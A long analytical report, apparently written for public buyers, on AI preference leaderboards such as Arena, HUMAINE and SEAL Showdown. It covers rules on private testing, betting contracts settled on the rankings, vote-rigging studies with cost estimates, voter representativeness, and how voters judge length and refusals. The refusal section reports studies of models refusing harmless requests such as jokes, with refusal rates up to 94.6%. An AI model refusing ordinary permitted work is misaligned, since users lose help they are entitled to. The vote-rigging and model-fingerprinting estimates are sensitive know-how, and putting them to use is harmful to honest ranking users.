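Arena's mid-2025 policy explicitly allowed each developer to test several private variants. It also offered developers a sample of up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model and introduced a public list of retired models. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of models that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary" until they received enough new votes after release. In its reply to the paper, Arena had promised this label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and had set the requirement at 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

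Arena's 2026 rules deal more directly with what went wrong with Llama 4. Its ranking includes only models that are available to the public or soon will be. Under the 30 April version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score published before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It then has two weeks to release the model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The current policy, which is a later version, requires the model to be available worldwide.

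Developers can still test as many private variants as Arena's system can handle, withdraw them, and keep the results to themselves. Singh and colleagues called for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on the number of variants, and Arena has adopted neither. The written confirmation guards against a switch of models, but a buyer can't learn from it how many other variants the developer tried.

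The votes used to calculate a published score can also change substantially after launch. Arena listed Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in several rankings in June 2026. Arena's changelog records that on 12 July it recalculated the model's scores in four of those rankings using only votes cast since 1 July. An agency that had saved the June score as evidence for a purchase would have been relying partly on votes that Arena no longer counted.

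### Who pays Arena

Arena makes these rules and also sells services to the companies that must follow them. It launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025, and its FAQ lists the customers as "enterprises, model labs, and developers." Angelopoulos announced that by June 2026 the service was bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) explains that customers pay according to how much they use, so this income is not guaranteed to recur. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, this pricing ties Arena's growth to how actively AI developers test and release models.

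Investors have put about $450 million into Arena. Its first round raised $100 million in May 2025, according to Bort's *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (2026), and it raised another $150 million in January 2026. In October 2026 it raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

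None of this shows that a customer has bought a better rank. Voting is blind, and crudely altering the scores would be risky for a company that sells trust in its measurements. Arena's conflict of interest resembles that of credit rating agencies, which are paid by the borrowers they rate. It is more likely to affect decisions that voters never see, such as how many private variants to accept, which models to show more often and when to retire one. A strict limit on private testing would restrict something that Arena's customers value. SiliconANGLE reported that the paid service also includes samples of the underlying feedback, so Arena now sells some of the unequal access to data that Singh and colleagues described.

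A public body that relies on the ranking could reasonably ask a bidder whether it pays Arena and how many variants it tested before release. Arena does not publish this information for each model, but the bidder has it.

### Matching the ranked model to the contract

An honest developer can also supply something other than what voters saw, because a model's name does not specify its settings or the software it runs in. In July 2026 Arena listed Claude Opus 5 separately at "high" and "max", settings that control how much the model reasons before it answers. More reasoning usually costs more and takes longer, so an agency may well buy a lower setting than the one that ranked well. Arena's coding ranking also has separate entries for some OpenAI models running inside Codex, the company's coding software, which a contract for the model alone would not include.

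Who hosts a model can matter too. Arena listed ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 under separate names when an outside company, fal.ai, hosted it, citing differences in hosting. A public body that buys through a cloud reseller should find out which service people voted on.

System prompts are harder to check. Arena's April 2026 policy let a developer choose the system prompt for its model, but the current policy no longer mentions system prompts. An agency will often write its own, for example to keep answers short or to refuse to give legal advice, and this may remove the behavior that won votes.

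The contract should therefore name the dated version, the reasoning setting, the host and any system prompt or surrounding software. The bidder should confirm in writing that these match the ranked entry, or list the differences. The contract should also set a rule for later changes, because Arena requires a newly listed model to stay available for only 30 days, while a public contract may run for years.

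If both versions are available, the agency can compare them blind on its own prompts, and a few hundred comparisons would usually reveal a gap of 50 points. If the ranked version is no longer available and the bidder cannot show that the two are the same, the agency should ignore the rank.

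## Betting contracts settled by the leaderboard, and the cost of rigging votes

On 16 May 2024 Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, notified the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) of a new contract tied to Arena's ranking. It would pay $1 if a Chinese company's model outranked the best model from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI before a given date, and nothing otherwise. Such contracts let anyone who can change a model's rank with dishonest votes profit from doing so. An agency that uses the same ranking needs to know how many dishonest votes it would take to change the order, and whether anyone would notice them.

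### A contract that needed no approval

Kalshi could list the contract without waiting for CFTC approval. US law lets an exchange certify that a new contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act and list it from the next business day. The CFTC can intervene, but if it doesn't, that does not mean it has studied the contract. The Act also requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This contract is as vulnerable to manipulation through the ranking as through trading, because rigged votes could change who gets paid.

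Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) certifies in a single sentence that the contract complies with the Act and the CFTC's regulations. Kalshi asked the CFTC to keep the supporting appendices confidential, including those on the source of the ranking and compliance with the Act's core principles, so the public cannot see whether Kalshi considered rigged votes. An agency should not take the listing as a sign that a regulator examined Arena's ranking and found it secure.

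Some of the published terms would suit someone rigging votes. Kalshi would check the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time each day, and a contract would pay out if the models were in the right order on just one morning. Later revisions to the ranking would not count, so the winning traders would keep their money even if Arena discovered false votes a week later and removed them.

Kalshi limited each trader's position to $25,000, defined as the most the trader could lose, but the possible gain is larger. If enough people were willing to sell at 10 cents per contract, a trader could buy 250,000 contracts for $25,000 and make a profit of $225,000 if the bet won.

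### Payouts on gaps that votes may not support

Kalshi certified another Arena contract on a Friday in November 2024 and planned to list it the following Monday. Its November *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) describes a bet on the gap between the best OpenAI score and the best Google score, in one-point steps. The contract's name describes this gap as a "difference in capability", although the scores measure only preference. Distinguishing a one-point gap from zero would take about 464,000 direct comparisons.

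Most of the 2026 contracts are bets on which model or company is in first place. Under the rules in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the winner is the model with the best "Rank (UB)", the top end of its rank interval. Kalshi breaks ties for first place by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release date. The rival platform Polymarket also breaks ties by score, but then by the alphabetical order of the companies' names, so Google would beat xAI in the example given in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*.

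These rules make sense for traders because a bet has to produce a winner, but they also turn a statistical tie into a full payout for one side. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), three Google models led Arena's text ranking on 24 November with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523. An 11-point lead means that the first model gets 51.6% of the votes against the second, and confirming it directly would take about 3,800 comparisons between the two. The order of the three did not matter on Polymarket, because Google would win either way, but a Kalshi trader who had picked the second model would have lost the whole stake. A tender that gave full marks to "the top-ranked model" would treat bidders the same way.

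Kalshi and Polymarket both use the ranking without style control, so any votes a model gains through length and formatting count towards the result. On 31 December 2026, Kalshi will check the ranking at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, so a change of leader between those times could affect only the Polymarket result.

According to DeFi Rate, trading on Polymarket's monthly contract reached $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026. Kalshi's October volume was about $97,000. These totals include every resale of a contract, so one person could win only a fraction of them. Some bets attract very little trading. Polymarket Explorer's *Will the next Google Gemini model added to the Arena leaderboard debut* shows $476 of trading on the score a new Gemini model would have the day after it first appeared. A new model's score is easy to move because it usually rests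 on few votes, but nobody could have made much money from moving that one.

Some contracts also restrict who may trade. Robinhood's *Top AI this week* (2026), a weekly contract from May, bars Arena's employees and anyone with important non-public information about the ranking. The second ban should exclude people at AI companies who have seen the scores of their private model variants. Neither ban mentions ordinary Arena voters, who can affect the result and bet on it.

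### The Reddit claim

In 2025 an anonymous Reddit user claimed to have rigged Arena votes and profited from bets on the outcome. Readers of the post estimated the profit at $10,000 to $15,000.

Such bets were available. In a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, Mousterou (2025) noted that on 3 January Polymarket gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of leading the ranking at the end of the month and ChatGPT a 13% chance. At those odds, a trader who could have rigged the votes to put ChatGPT first would have turned every 13 cents bet into a dollar.

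Arena denied that the attack could have worked. It said that a simple script would not get past its protections, that an attacker might not notice their votes being filtered out, and that it would release a test showing this kind of attack failing. The post then disappeared from Reddit, reportedly at Arena's request.

Sceptical readers pointed out that Arena's denial described its defences in general but did not say that it had found and blocked these particular votes, even though the post gave enough detail to look for them. That criticism is fair, but the user's story remains unproven. An honest trader could have won the same bets by luck, and nobody has published voting records that would settle the question.

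### How many votes it would take

Two research teams have estimated the cost of rigging. Each added false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past Arena votes, not to the live site, and recalculated the scores.

The main obstacle to rigging votes is that Arena hides the models' names. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that this protection is weak because each model has recognisable habits of wording. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who studied deleted votes.) For most of the 22 models they tested, a simple program could tell the target model's answers from others with more than 95% accuracy, given suitable prompts.

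They then simulated a rigger who voted only when the program detected the target. Moving a highly ranked model up or down by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes.

| Model and starting place | Votes it already had | Goal | False votes needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd | 20,071 | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o, 3rd | 77,509 | 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
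| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 47,703 | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th | 2,443 | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The simulation needed far more conversations than votes because it drew models almost evenly, so the target rarely appeared. The real site draws some models far more often. If the target appeared at the peak share of 34% that Singh and colleagues recorded, a rigger could collect 696 votes in about 2,000 conversations. Arena shows leading models more often, so rigging votes on them takes fewer conversations.

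The 95% accuracy overstates how well the program would work on the live site, because half of the answers in the test came from the target. On a site with 129 equally common models, a program that wrongly flagged 5% of other models' answers would raise more than six false alarms for every correct one. The rigger would cast many useless votes, which would give Arena more suspicious behavior to notice.

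Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a rigger doesn't have to wait for the target model to appear in a battle. The Bradley–Terry model calculates all scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. Their simulated rigger tried to identify both models in every battle and voted for whichever result would help the target most. With 20,000 false votes, this moved the target up about ten places on average, compared with about four for a rigger who voted only in the target's own battles.

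Those gains come from an idealised test in which the rigger always knew the models' names. Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a program that had to guess the names. In that test, the two versions of their method raised models by an average of five and three places. They write that hundreds of false votes can improve a model's rank, but the ten-place gain took an average of about 2,000 votes per place. The targets in the main tests were mostly older, weaker models that began around 92nd place, while bettors and public buyers care mainly about the top ranks.

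Arena has collected many more votes since these studies, but this protects the leading models less than one might expect. The difficulty of rigging a model's rank depends mostly on how many votes it and its close rivals have, and new models start with few. The model in second place in November 2026 had almost the same number of votes as the Gemini model in the table. On France's compar:IA, which is smaller than Arena, roughly 115 extra wins would have closed the Mistral model's 7-point gap to first place in June 2026, if its opponents were about as strong as it was and nobody filtered the votes out.

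### What the defences can stop

Without any defences, Huang and colleagues estimated, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the target. They expressed the total cost as:

cost = (N/m) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the program

N is the number of conversations or votes, and m is the number that one account can make before the site stops it. Dividing N by m and rounding up gives the number of accounts needed. With a limit of 100 conversations per account, for example, the 45,000 conversations in the first row of the table would require 450 accounts.

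Most practical defences raise one of these costs. Huang and colleagues report that Arena already had protection against bots, limits on how fast people can vote and detection of malicious users, and that it was adding logins and a test to tell people from machines. Several members of the team came from Arena, including its present chief executive, Angelopoulos, so they had inside knowledge of the defences, but their study is not an independent audit.

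Another option is to reject or discount repeated prompts. Huang and colleagues put the cost of preparing each new prompt at $2.20, so 45,000 conversations would cost $99,000. That is the cost if the rigger must retrain the program for every prompt. Min and colleagues found that their program still worked on prompts it had never seen, so the real cost could be far lower. Their program also identified most of the answers they collected from Arena itself, with 22 to 30 out of 30 correct depending on the model and prompt set.

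Detecting dishonest voters is harder. Huang and colleagues proposed a statistical test that compares a person's votes with those of ordinary users. The test caught a rigger who voted at random in battles without the target model, but missed one who voted according to the public ranking in those battles. Min and colleagues similarly found that when about 20% of a rigger's votes were ordinary, the detection rate dropped to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%.

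Huang and colleagues suggested publishing slightly inaccurate scores to catch riggers who copy the ranking, because anyone who followed those scores would stand out. Adding more noise made riggers easier to detect but the published order less accurate. A free website might accept that trade-off, but a public body could hardly defend an award based on a deliberately altered ranking.

Min and colleagues tried discarding unlikely results instead. Their strictest filter deleted every vote in which a model with more than a 70% predicted chance of winning had lost. Their rigger still gained about six places, down from about ten. Such a filter would also remove many honest votes, since voters sometimes prefer the model predicted to lose, and it would make errors in the current ranking harder to correct.

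These results all come from simulations. Even a count of the votes Arena removes as anomalous would not show how many dishonest votes remain. When Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

### Moving the ranking with honest votes

A developer can also improve its model's position without anyone casting a false vote. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this in November on just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They found the language in which each model did best and added up to 10,000 copies of real battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian. A search for dishonest voters would not detect this, because every added vote reflected a real preference.

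In tests, entering extra models also changed the rankings. A model gains on a rival if the added models usually lose to it but beat the rival. Adding ten copies of one well-chosen model lifted another from 19th place to fourth, although most gains were between one and seven places. Combining extra models with selected prompts raised one model by 45 places.

Fleisig and colleagues explain this through the Borda count, an election method in which candidates earn a point for each rival a voter ranks below them. The Bradley–Terry model scores AI models in much the same way. Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, and researchers documented that politicians there gained from extra candidates and tactical votes. The same tactics seem to have been much less effective in Nauru, where a second choice counts half as much as a first, a third choice a third as much, and so on.

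A similar weighting for AI models cut the largest gain that extra entries could produce from 15 places to eight. The average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the weighting would mainly prevent extreme cases. Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering selected prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. They knew of no ranking that already protected against either tactic.

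Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed to move a model up a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the ranking's total votes. In the 100,000-vote data, fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes could raise many models by two or three places. Arena's text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same gain would take about 100,000 dishonest votes if votes were spread in the same way, though a newly listed model could need far fewer. Arena's rankings for coding and web search are closer in size to the data in the study.

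### When a public contract is at stake

No confirmed case of rigged Arena votes seems to have become public in 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful rigging would look like ordinary voting. Bettors have tried to influence other markets. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) refers to a series of manipulators uncovered on Kalshi and Polymarket in the months before August. The 21-year-old behind the fake election polls in that report said he wanted to see how quickly they would spread and was not trying to profit.

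A public contract would change the size of the reward and who could receive it. Suppose a contract would bring the winner $2 million in profit, and first place in the ranking raises a bidder's chance of winning by ten percentage points. First place is then worth $200,000 to that bidder. That is more than the estimated $99,000 cost of an attack that needs a new prompt every time, and the bidder does not need traders to take the other side of a bet.

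A developer can also rig votes more easily than an outsider. Huang and colleagues point out that it can recognize its own model on Arena by recording the model's answers or giving them a hidden mark. It could also pay real people to vote, which they considered almost impossible to prevent.

However, a company has more to lose than an anonymous bettor. If caught, it could face fraud charges and be excluded from future contracts, and an employee might report the scheme. These risks would probably deter most large developers, but they would do less to deter a reseller, an investor or an enthusiastic supporter acting alone. If an agency found suspicious votes for a bidder's model, it might be unable to tell whether the bidder was responsible. Disqualifying the bidder anyway would give rivals a reason to plant such votes.

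Selected prompts are harder for procurement rules to address because they need not involve deception. A company could invite its customers in one country to visit Arena and vote for whichever answers they prefer. If its model is strongest in their language, that model will probably rise in the ranking.

An agency can reduce the incentive to rig votes by using scores recorded before it announced the tender, preferably from several dates. Nobody can then rig votes to win that tender, although votes rigged for an earlier bet could still affect the scores. Giving the ranking only a small share of the marks also makes rigging less worthwhile.

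Both main rankings are hard to check for past rigging. Arena can link votes to the people who cast them, but outsiders see only part of its data. compar:IA's votes are public, but it has no user accounts, so an outside auditor could not tell whether 115 surprising wins came from 115 people or from one.

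## Whose preferences a ranking records

A ranking reflects only the preferences of the people who voted, even if every vote is honest and comes from a different person. An agency that cites a ranking needs to know whether the voters resemble the people its decision will affect.

### What Arena publishes about its voters

Arena's voters are self-selected, and most of what Arena publishes about them concerns their prompts. The company's January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, reported users in 150 countries. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, prompts from mid-2025 came in over 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English. About 26% involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics.

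LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* sorts prompts into 23 fields of work. Software and IT accounts for about 28% of prompts, writing and language for 25%, and science for 17%, though one prompt can belong to several fields. An AI model assigned the fields by reading the prompts, so these figures do not show voters' jobs. Another AI model labelled 5.5% of prompts as "expert" in the same way. Arena describes the Expert ranking on its help page as using prompts from "expert contributors", but people who are not experts can write such prompts too. For example, a law student revising for an exam can write a question that reads like a barrister's.

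The vote files that Arena released in July 2025 identify each session but not the voter's age, sex, education, country or job. They also have no identifier linking one person's sessions. One session contains 118 votes, presumably all from the same person. Omitting these details protects voters' privacy but prevents outsiders from checking who shaped the ranking.

LMArena told visitors that more votes would make its ranking more "reliable and representative." More votes reduce chance error, but they make the ranking more representative only if they come from people it underrepresents. Another million votes from programmers would make it less representative.

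AutoEval scores estimate how the same voters would rank models that nobody has voted on yet. Arena trains a scoring model on millions of past votes, then uses it to compare a new model's answers with those of older models. In a test on models released after April 2026, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. This is good evidence that AutoEval predicts the preferences of Arena's voters, including any that differ from the public's.

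### HUMAINE, a ranking with recruited voters

Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, built a ranking called HUMAINE to avoid self-selection. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe recruiting 23,404 people in the US and UK. They divided recruitment among 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Prolific's *HUMAINE* gives the target as about 1,000 people per group. A 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat could count towards three groups.

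Participants earned £9 an hour. Each chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then compared the models on four qualities and picked an overall winner. This typically took about 15 minutes in total. The study collected 119,890 judgments on 28 models, or about 24,000 comparisons with five judgments each.

Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model so that each AI model had a general score and an adjustment for every group. For any participant, the predicted advantage of model A over model B is:

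(general score of A − general score of B) + (group adjustments of A − group adjustments of B)/√3

A model's group adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one each for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, divided by √3. The division keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. For the final ranking, the researchers weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the population in census data. Oversampling a small group therefore gave the researchers more information about it without giving its members extra influence on the ranking.

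Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best-liked model. Preferences varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

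Some of this movement is probably due to chance. Each group made 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, so a typical model appeared in only 130 to 190 of them. On Arena's 400-point scale, those votes alone would give each score a margin of error of 50 to 60 points, which is more than the gap between first and 20th place in Arena's November 2026 ranking. The statistical model narrows the margin by pooling information across groups, but Magistral's exact place among older Britons remains uncertain.

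The finding about age is more reliable than any single rank. The groups were of similar size, so chance alone should have moved ranks by similar amounts for all three traits. The small difference between politics and ethnicity is less reliable, because ethnic groups disagreed more than political ones in Prolific's earlier launch data.

Prolific sells access to the kind of panel HUMAINE used, so it benefits if buyers distrust open voting. Yet it conceded on its launch page that group differences were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". The study did not establish why older and younger people disagreed. Participants chose their own topics, so the two groups may have asked for different things and might have agreed if they had judged the same pair of answers. Petrova and colleagues did not stratify by sex, education or income, any of which might matter as much as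 age.

The age finding may be relevant to France's compar:IA, where many voters are pupils or students. Their youth might have helped Mistral Medium 3.1 reach first place, but this is uncertain because HUMAINE tested a different Mistral model on British and American adults.

### Who votes in Scale AI's ranking

Voters in SEAL Showdown, the rival ranking run by the data-labelling company Scale AI, come from the company's pool of contributors. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that they are not paid to vote but get free access to leading models. The company verifies their identities and allows each person one account.

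Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the voters behind its ranking. About 32% live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Their median age is 31, only 7.4% are 55 or older, and 88.6% have a degree. Voters who each made fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the activity, so frequent voters do not dominate.

Scale AI advertises the rankings as "representative" because the voters come from more than 100 countries and 200 professional domains, but a group can span 100 countries and still consist mainly of young graduates. Scale AI has at least published the figures that let a buyer see this.

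### Whether reweighting solves the problem

An operator can correct for an unusual set of voters by giving more weight to votes from underrepresented groups, much as official patient surveys adjust for differences between hospitals' patients. To do this, the operator must know each voter's traits and have enough votes from every group. Outsiders cannot make this correction with Arena's released files, which omit voters' traits.

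Scale AI has the traits, but its figures show how much precision reweighting can cost. Suppose an agency wants a ranking for a population in which 35% of adults are 55 or older, and every voter casts the same number of votes. Each older person's vote must count 35/7.4, or 4.7 times, and each younger person's 65/92.6, or 0.7 times. To find how many more votes the weighted ranking needs for the same precision, divide the square of each group's target share by its actual share and add the results:

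0.35²/0.074 + 0.65²/0.926 ≈ 2.11

Ten thousand weighted votes are therefore about as informative as 4,700 from a sample that already had the right age mix, so the margin of error grows by 45%.

Adjusting for several traits at once is harder. Only 5.1% of Scale AI's voters have a high school education or less. If age and education were unrelated, about 38 voters in every 10,000 would be both 55 or older and in that education group, which is too few for a reliable sample even with weighting. These voters also chose to join an AI company's platform, so they may have little in common with people of the same age and schooling who did not.

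Arena has tried recalculating its ranking with equal weight for eight fields of work, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out as the best generalist. Arena left out the other 15 fields to avoid a "blowup in variance", in which a few votes in small fields would have had too much influence.

### Whether category rankings solve it

Ranking models separately for each subject avoids mixing votes on coding with votes on poetry, but each ranking still combines the preferences of everyone who asks about that subject. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used about 108,000 Showdown comparisons and job titles from voters' CVs to show that profession affected which models people preferred, even after accounting for the prompt's topic. In coding, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other voters did.

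The test shows that professions differ, although the differences could be small. Some of the differences may come from the questions, since engineers and hobbyists ask for different things under the heading of "coding". Whatever the cause, a coding ranking dominated by hobbyists may not suit a buyer choosing a model for a team of engineers.

Professionals often write only a small share of the questions about their own field. Gu and colleagues found that legal professionals wrote only 3.7% of the questions about law and policy on Scale AI's chat platform, and healthcare professionals wrote 11% of those about health. More than half of the legal professionals' questions in their own field were highly difficult. If Arena's visitors are similar, its ranking for legal and government work mainly records what laypeople think of answers to legal questions. Such a ranking could suit a public advice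 service better than a ministry's legal department.

Narrower categories also have fewer votes. In Arena's first Expert ranking, the leading model's score had a margin of error of 26 points, compared with 11 for the same model in the reweighted ranking of eight fields.

### The same ranking from two different electorates

A single ranking can hide the preferences of a large minority, even when the sample is perfectly representative. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, A to F, and two imaginary electorates.

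In the divided electorate, 60% of people rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The mixed electorate consists of ten equal groups, each with a different order. In both electorates, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in any pairing. The Bradley–Terry model uses only these pairwise results, so it ranks the models from A to F both times.

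| | Divided electorate | Mixed electorate |
|---|---|---|
| People's favourite models | A 60%, F 40% | A 50%, B 30%, C 20% |
| A's share of votes against F | 60% | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry top three | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| People whose favourite is in the top three | 60% | 100% |
| Best choice in the top three for the worst-served people | Their fourth choice | Their favourite |

If a public body offered its staff the top three models, everyone in the mixed electorate would find their favourite, but the best option for 40% of the divided electorate would be C, their fourth choice.

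Reweighting by age or profession would not help if the 40% already had the right share of the votes. Category rankings would help only if the two camps asked about different subjects. The electorates differ in which preferences occur together in the same person. Everyone who prefers F to A also prefers F to B in the divided electorate, but prefers B to F in the mixed one. A ranking that treats each vote separately discards this information.

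### A ranking that includes large minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability, from research on electing committees. A list of the top *k* models meets this standard if no more than 1/*k* of people prefer any one excluded model to every model on the list. For a top three, the limit is one third. The list A, B, C fails in the divided electorate because 40% of people prefer F to all three, while A, B, F passes.

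The researchers want a ranking to meet this standard wherever a reader stops, whether at the top three or the top ten. Their method builds the list in rounds, each time looking for models that suit the people whom earlier choices served badly. It does not require data on anyone's age or job.

The method needs far more comparisons from each voter. The number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, and the site must choose each pair based on that person's earlier answers. About 60% of Showdown's voters have made three comparisons or fewer. The method also assumes that a person's preferences stay consistent from one prompt to the next, and it cannot be applied to votes a site has already collected.

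The method's mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the standard. For a full ranking, it ensures only that the dissatisfied share stays below about 64/*k*. For a top ten, that limit is 640%, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence that the method works on short lists comes from simulations.

Haghtalab and colleagues used Arena data on 20 leading models to simulate voters whose preferences clustered around Arena's rankings for 20 categories of prompt. When the voters kept close to their category's ranking, the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking failed the standard for the top four and the top five, while two versions of the new method met it for every length of list. When preferences within each category varied widely, the ordinary ranking met it too. The results make it plausible that Arena's top five neglects a sizeable group, but they don't measure how many real people that affects because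 the voters were simulated.

Local stability also cannot help an agency that will buy only one model. With a list of one, the limit is 100% of people, so any model passes. The standard is more useful for a catalogue from which each employee or department can choose.

### The public, the staff and the citizens served

How representative a ranking should be, and of whom, depends on the decision. A government funding models for general use has good reason to consult a cross-section of the public, as South Korea did with a quota panel when allocating state computing power. A ministry buying a drafting tool for 400 lawyers should care more about what those lawyers prefer. A national panel could mislead it, even if the panel closely matched the census.

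Most users of a chatbot for pension claimants are older, so HUMAINE's results for people aged 55 and over would be more relevant to buying one than its ranking for the whole population. A British pensions office that relied on younger people's votes would see Magistral in second place, but the age group it serves ranked the model tenth.

Sometimes the people most affected by a model's answers never see them. If caseworkers use a model to summarise benefit claims, they may prefer short summaries, while a claimant needs the summary to include the medical details the claim depends on. A vote among caseworkers would leave out the claimant's interest, so the agency would have to check separately for missing facts.

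An agency can run blind comparisons with its own staff or service users and record the few participant traits that matter for the purchase. Detecting a 50-point difference in how strongly two groups prefer one model would take about 760 comparisons from each group, twice as many as detecting a 50-point gap between two models. If the groups clearly want different models, the agency might do better to license both than to buy the one with the higher average.

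## What voters reward, and the safety problems they cannot see

An agency could recruit the right voters and still learn little about whether a model is accurate or safe, because voters can judge only what they see in an answer. They reward some qualities that a public body would want, such as clear wording, but also others that are useless to it or even harmful.

### Length and presentation

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena battles with a single user prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer than average won 7.9 percentage points more often and lost 5.8 points less often, after controlling for the competing models and whether either refused. An answer closer in meaning to the prompt gained only 0.6 points per standard deviation.

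A model that always wrote answers one standard deviation longer would gain about 47 points on Arena's scale, if a tie counts as half a win. In November 2026, 39 points separated first place from 20th. Some of the gain from length may be deserved, but voters tend to mark down short answers, so an agency that needs them will tend to find suitable models ranked lower unless it uses the ranking with style control.

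The effects of formatting and tone are harder to isolate because both often vary with the length of the answer. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4, which gave long answers full of formatting and emoticons, ranked 30 places above the version people could download, but the two may have differed in other ways too.

### How voters treat refusals

Pasch mainly studied what happens when a model declines to answer. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or decency. A technical refusal cites a lack of ability or information, as when the model cannot look up today's gold price. In a disclaimer, the model raises similar concerns but still attempts the task. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a program that sorted the rest with 88% accuracy.

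| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Many of the ties probably come from battles in which both models refused. Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised its chance of losing by 32, after controlling for the models, the opponent's type of answer and the length of both answers. The estimates for a technical refusal were 21 and 16 points.

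By these estimates, a model that gave ethical refusals to 5% more prompts than its rivals would lose about 1.7 percentage points of its vote share, or roughly 12 points of score, which would noticeably affect its ranking. Pasch's data come from a time when versions of GPT-4 led Arena, so the penalty may have changed. Models still differ greatly in how often they refuse, though. When Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 leading models the same biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

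Voters often had good reason to dislike refusals. About 70% of the ethical refusals in Pasch's data were to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as harmful, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusing such requests makes a model less useful and no safer. But when the tool flagged a prompt as a request for help with illegal activity, refusals still lost 34% of the time and won only 15%.

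One reason may be that people pay little attention to why the user is asking. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in people's judgments of how ethically appropriate the response was, while the user's intent explained 0.04%.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch made no adjustment to isolate cause and effect, although both answers in an Arena battle respond to the same prompt. Kireyev's own method uses the fact that the same model may, by chance, either refuse a prompt or answer it, and compares users who sent nearly identical prompts. In about half of the cases that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write back. The other cases showed no clear effect. Refusals therefore seem to put some users off, but how much depends on the model and its users.

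Replacing the voters with AI judges would change the result. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than people did. Arena's AutoEval scores would probably not show this difference, because they predict human votes.

### Errors that voters miss

The best way to test whether voters notice factual errors is to check the facts. Berkeley graduate students did this for Chiang and colleagues, and the crowd's votes matched their verdicts in about 73% to 83% of cases, though one model in each pairing was much stronger than the other. In 2026, Arena used AI agents to run a much larger check and found that accuracy and preference were largely independent.

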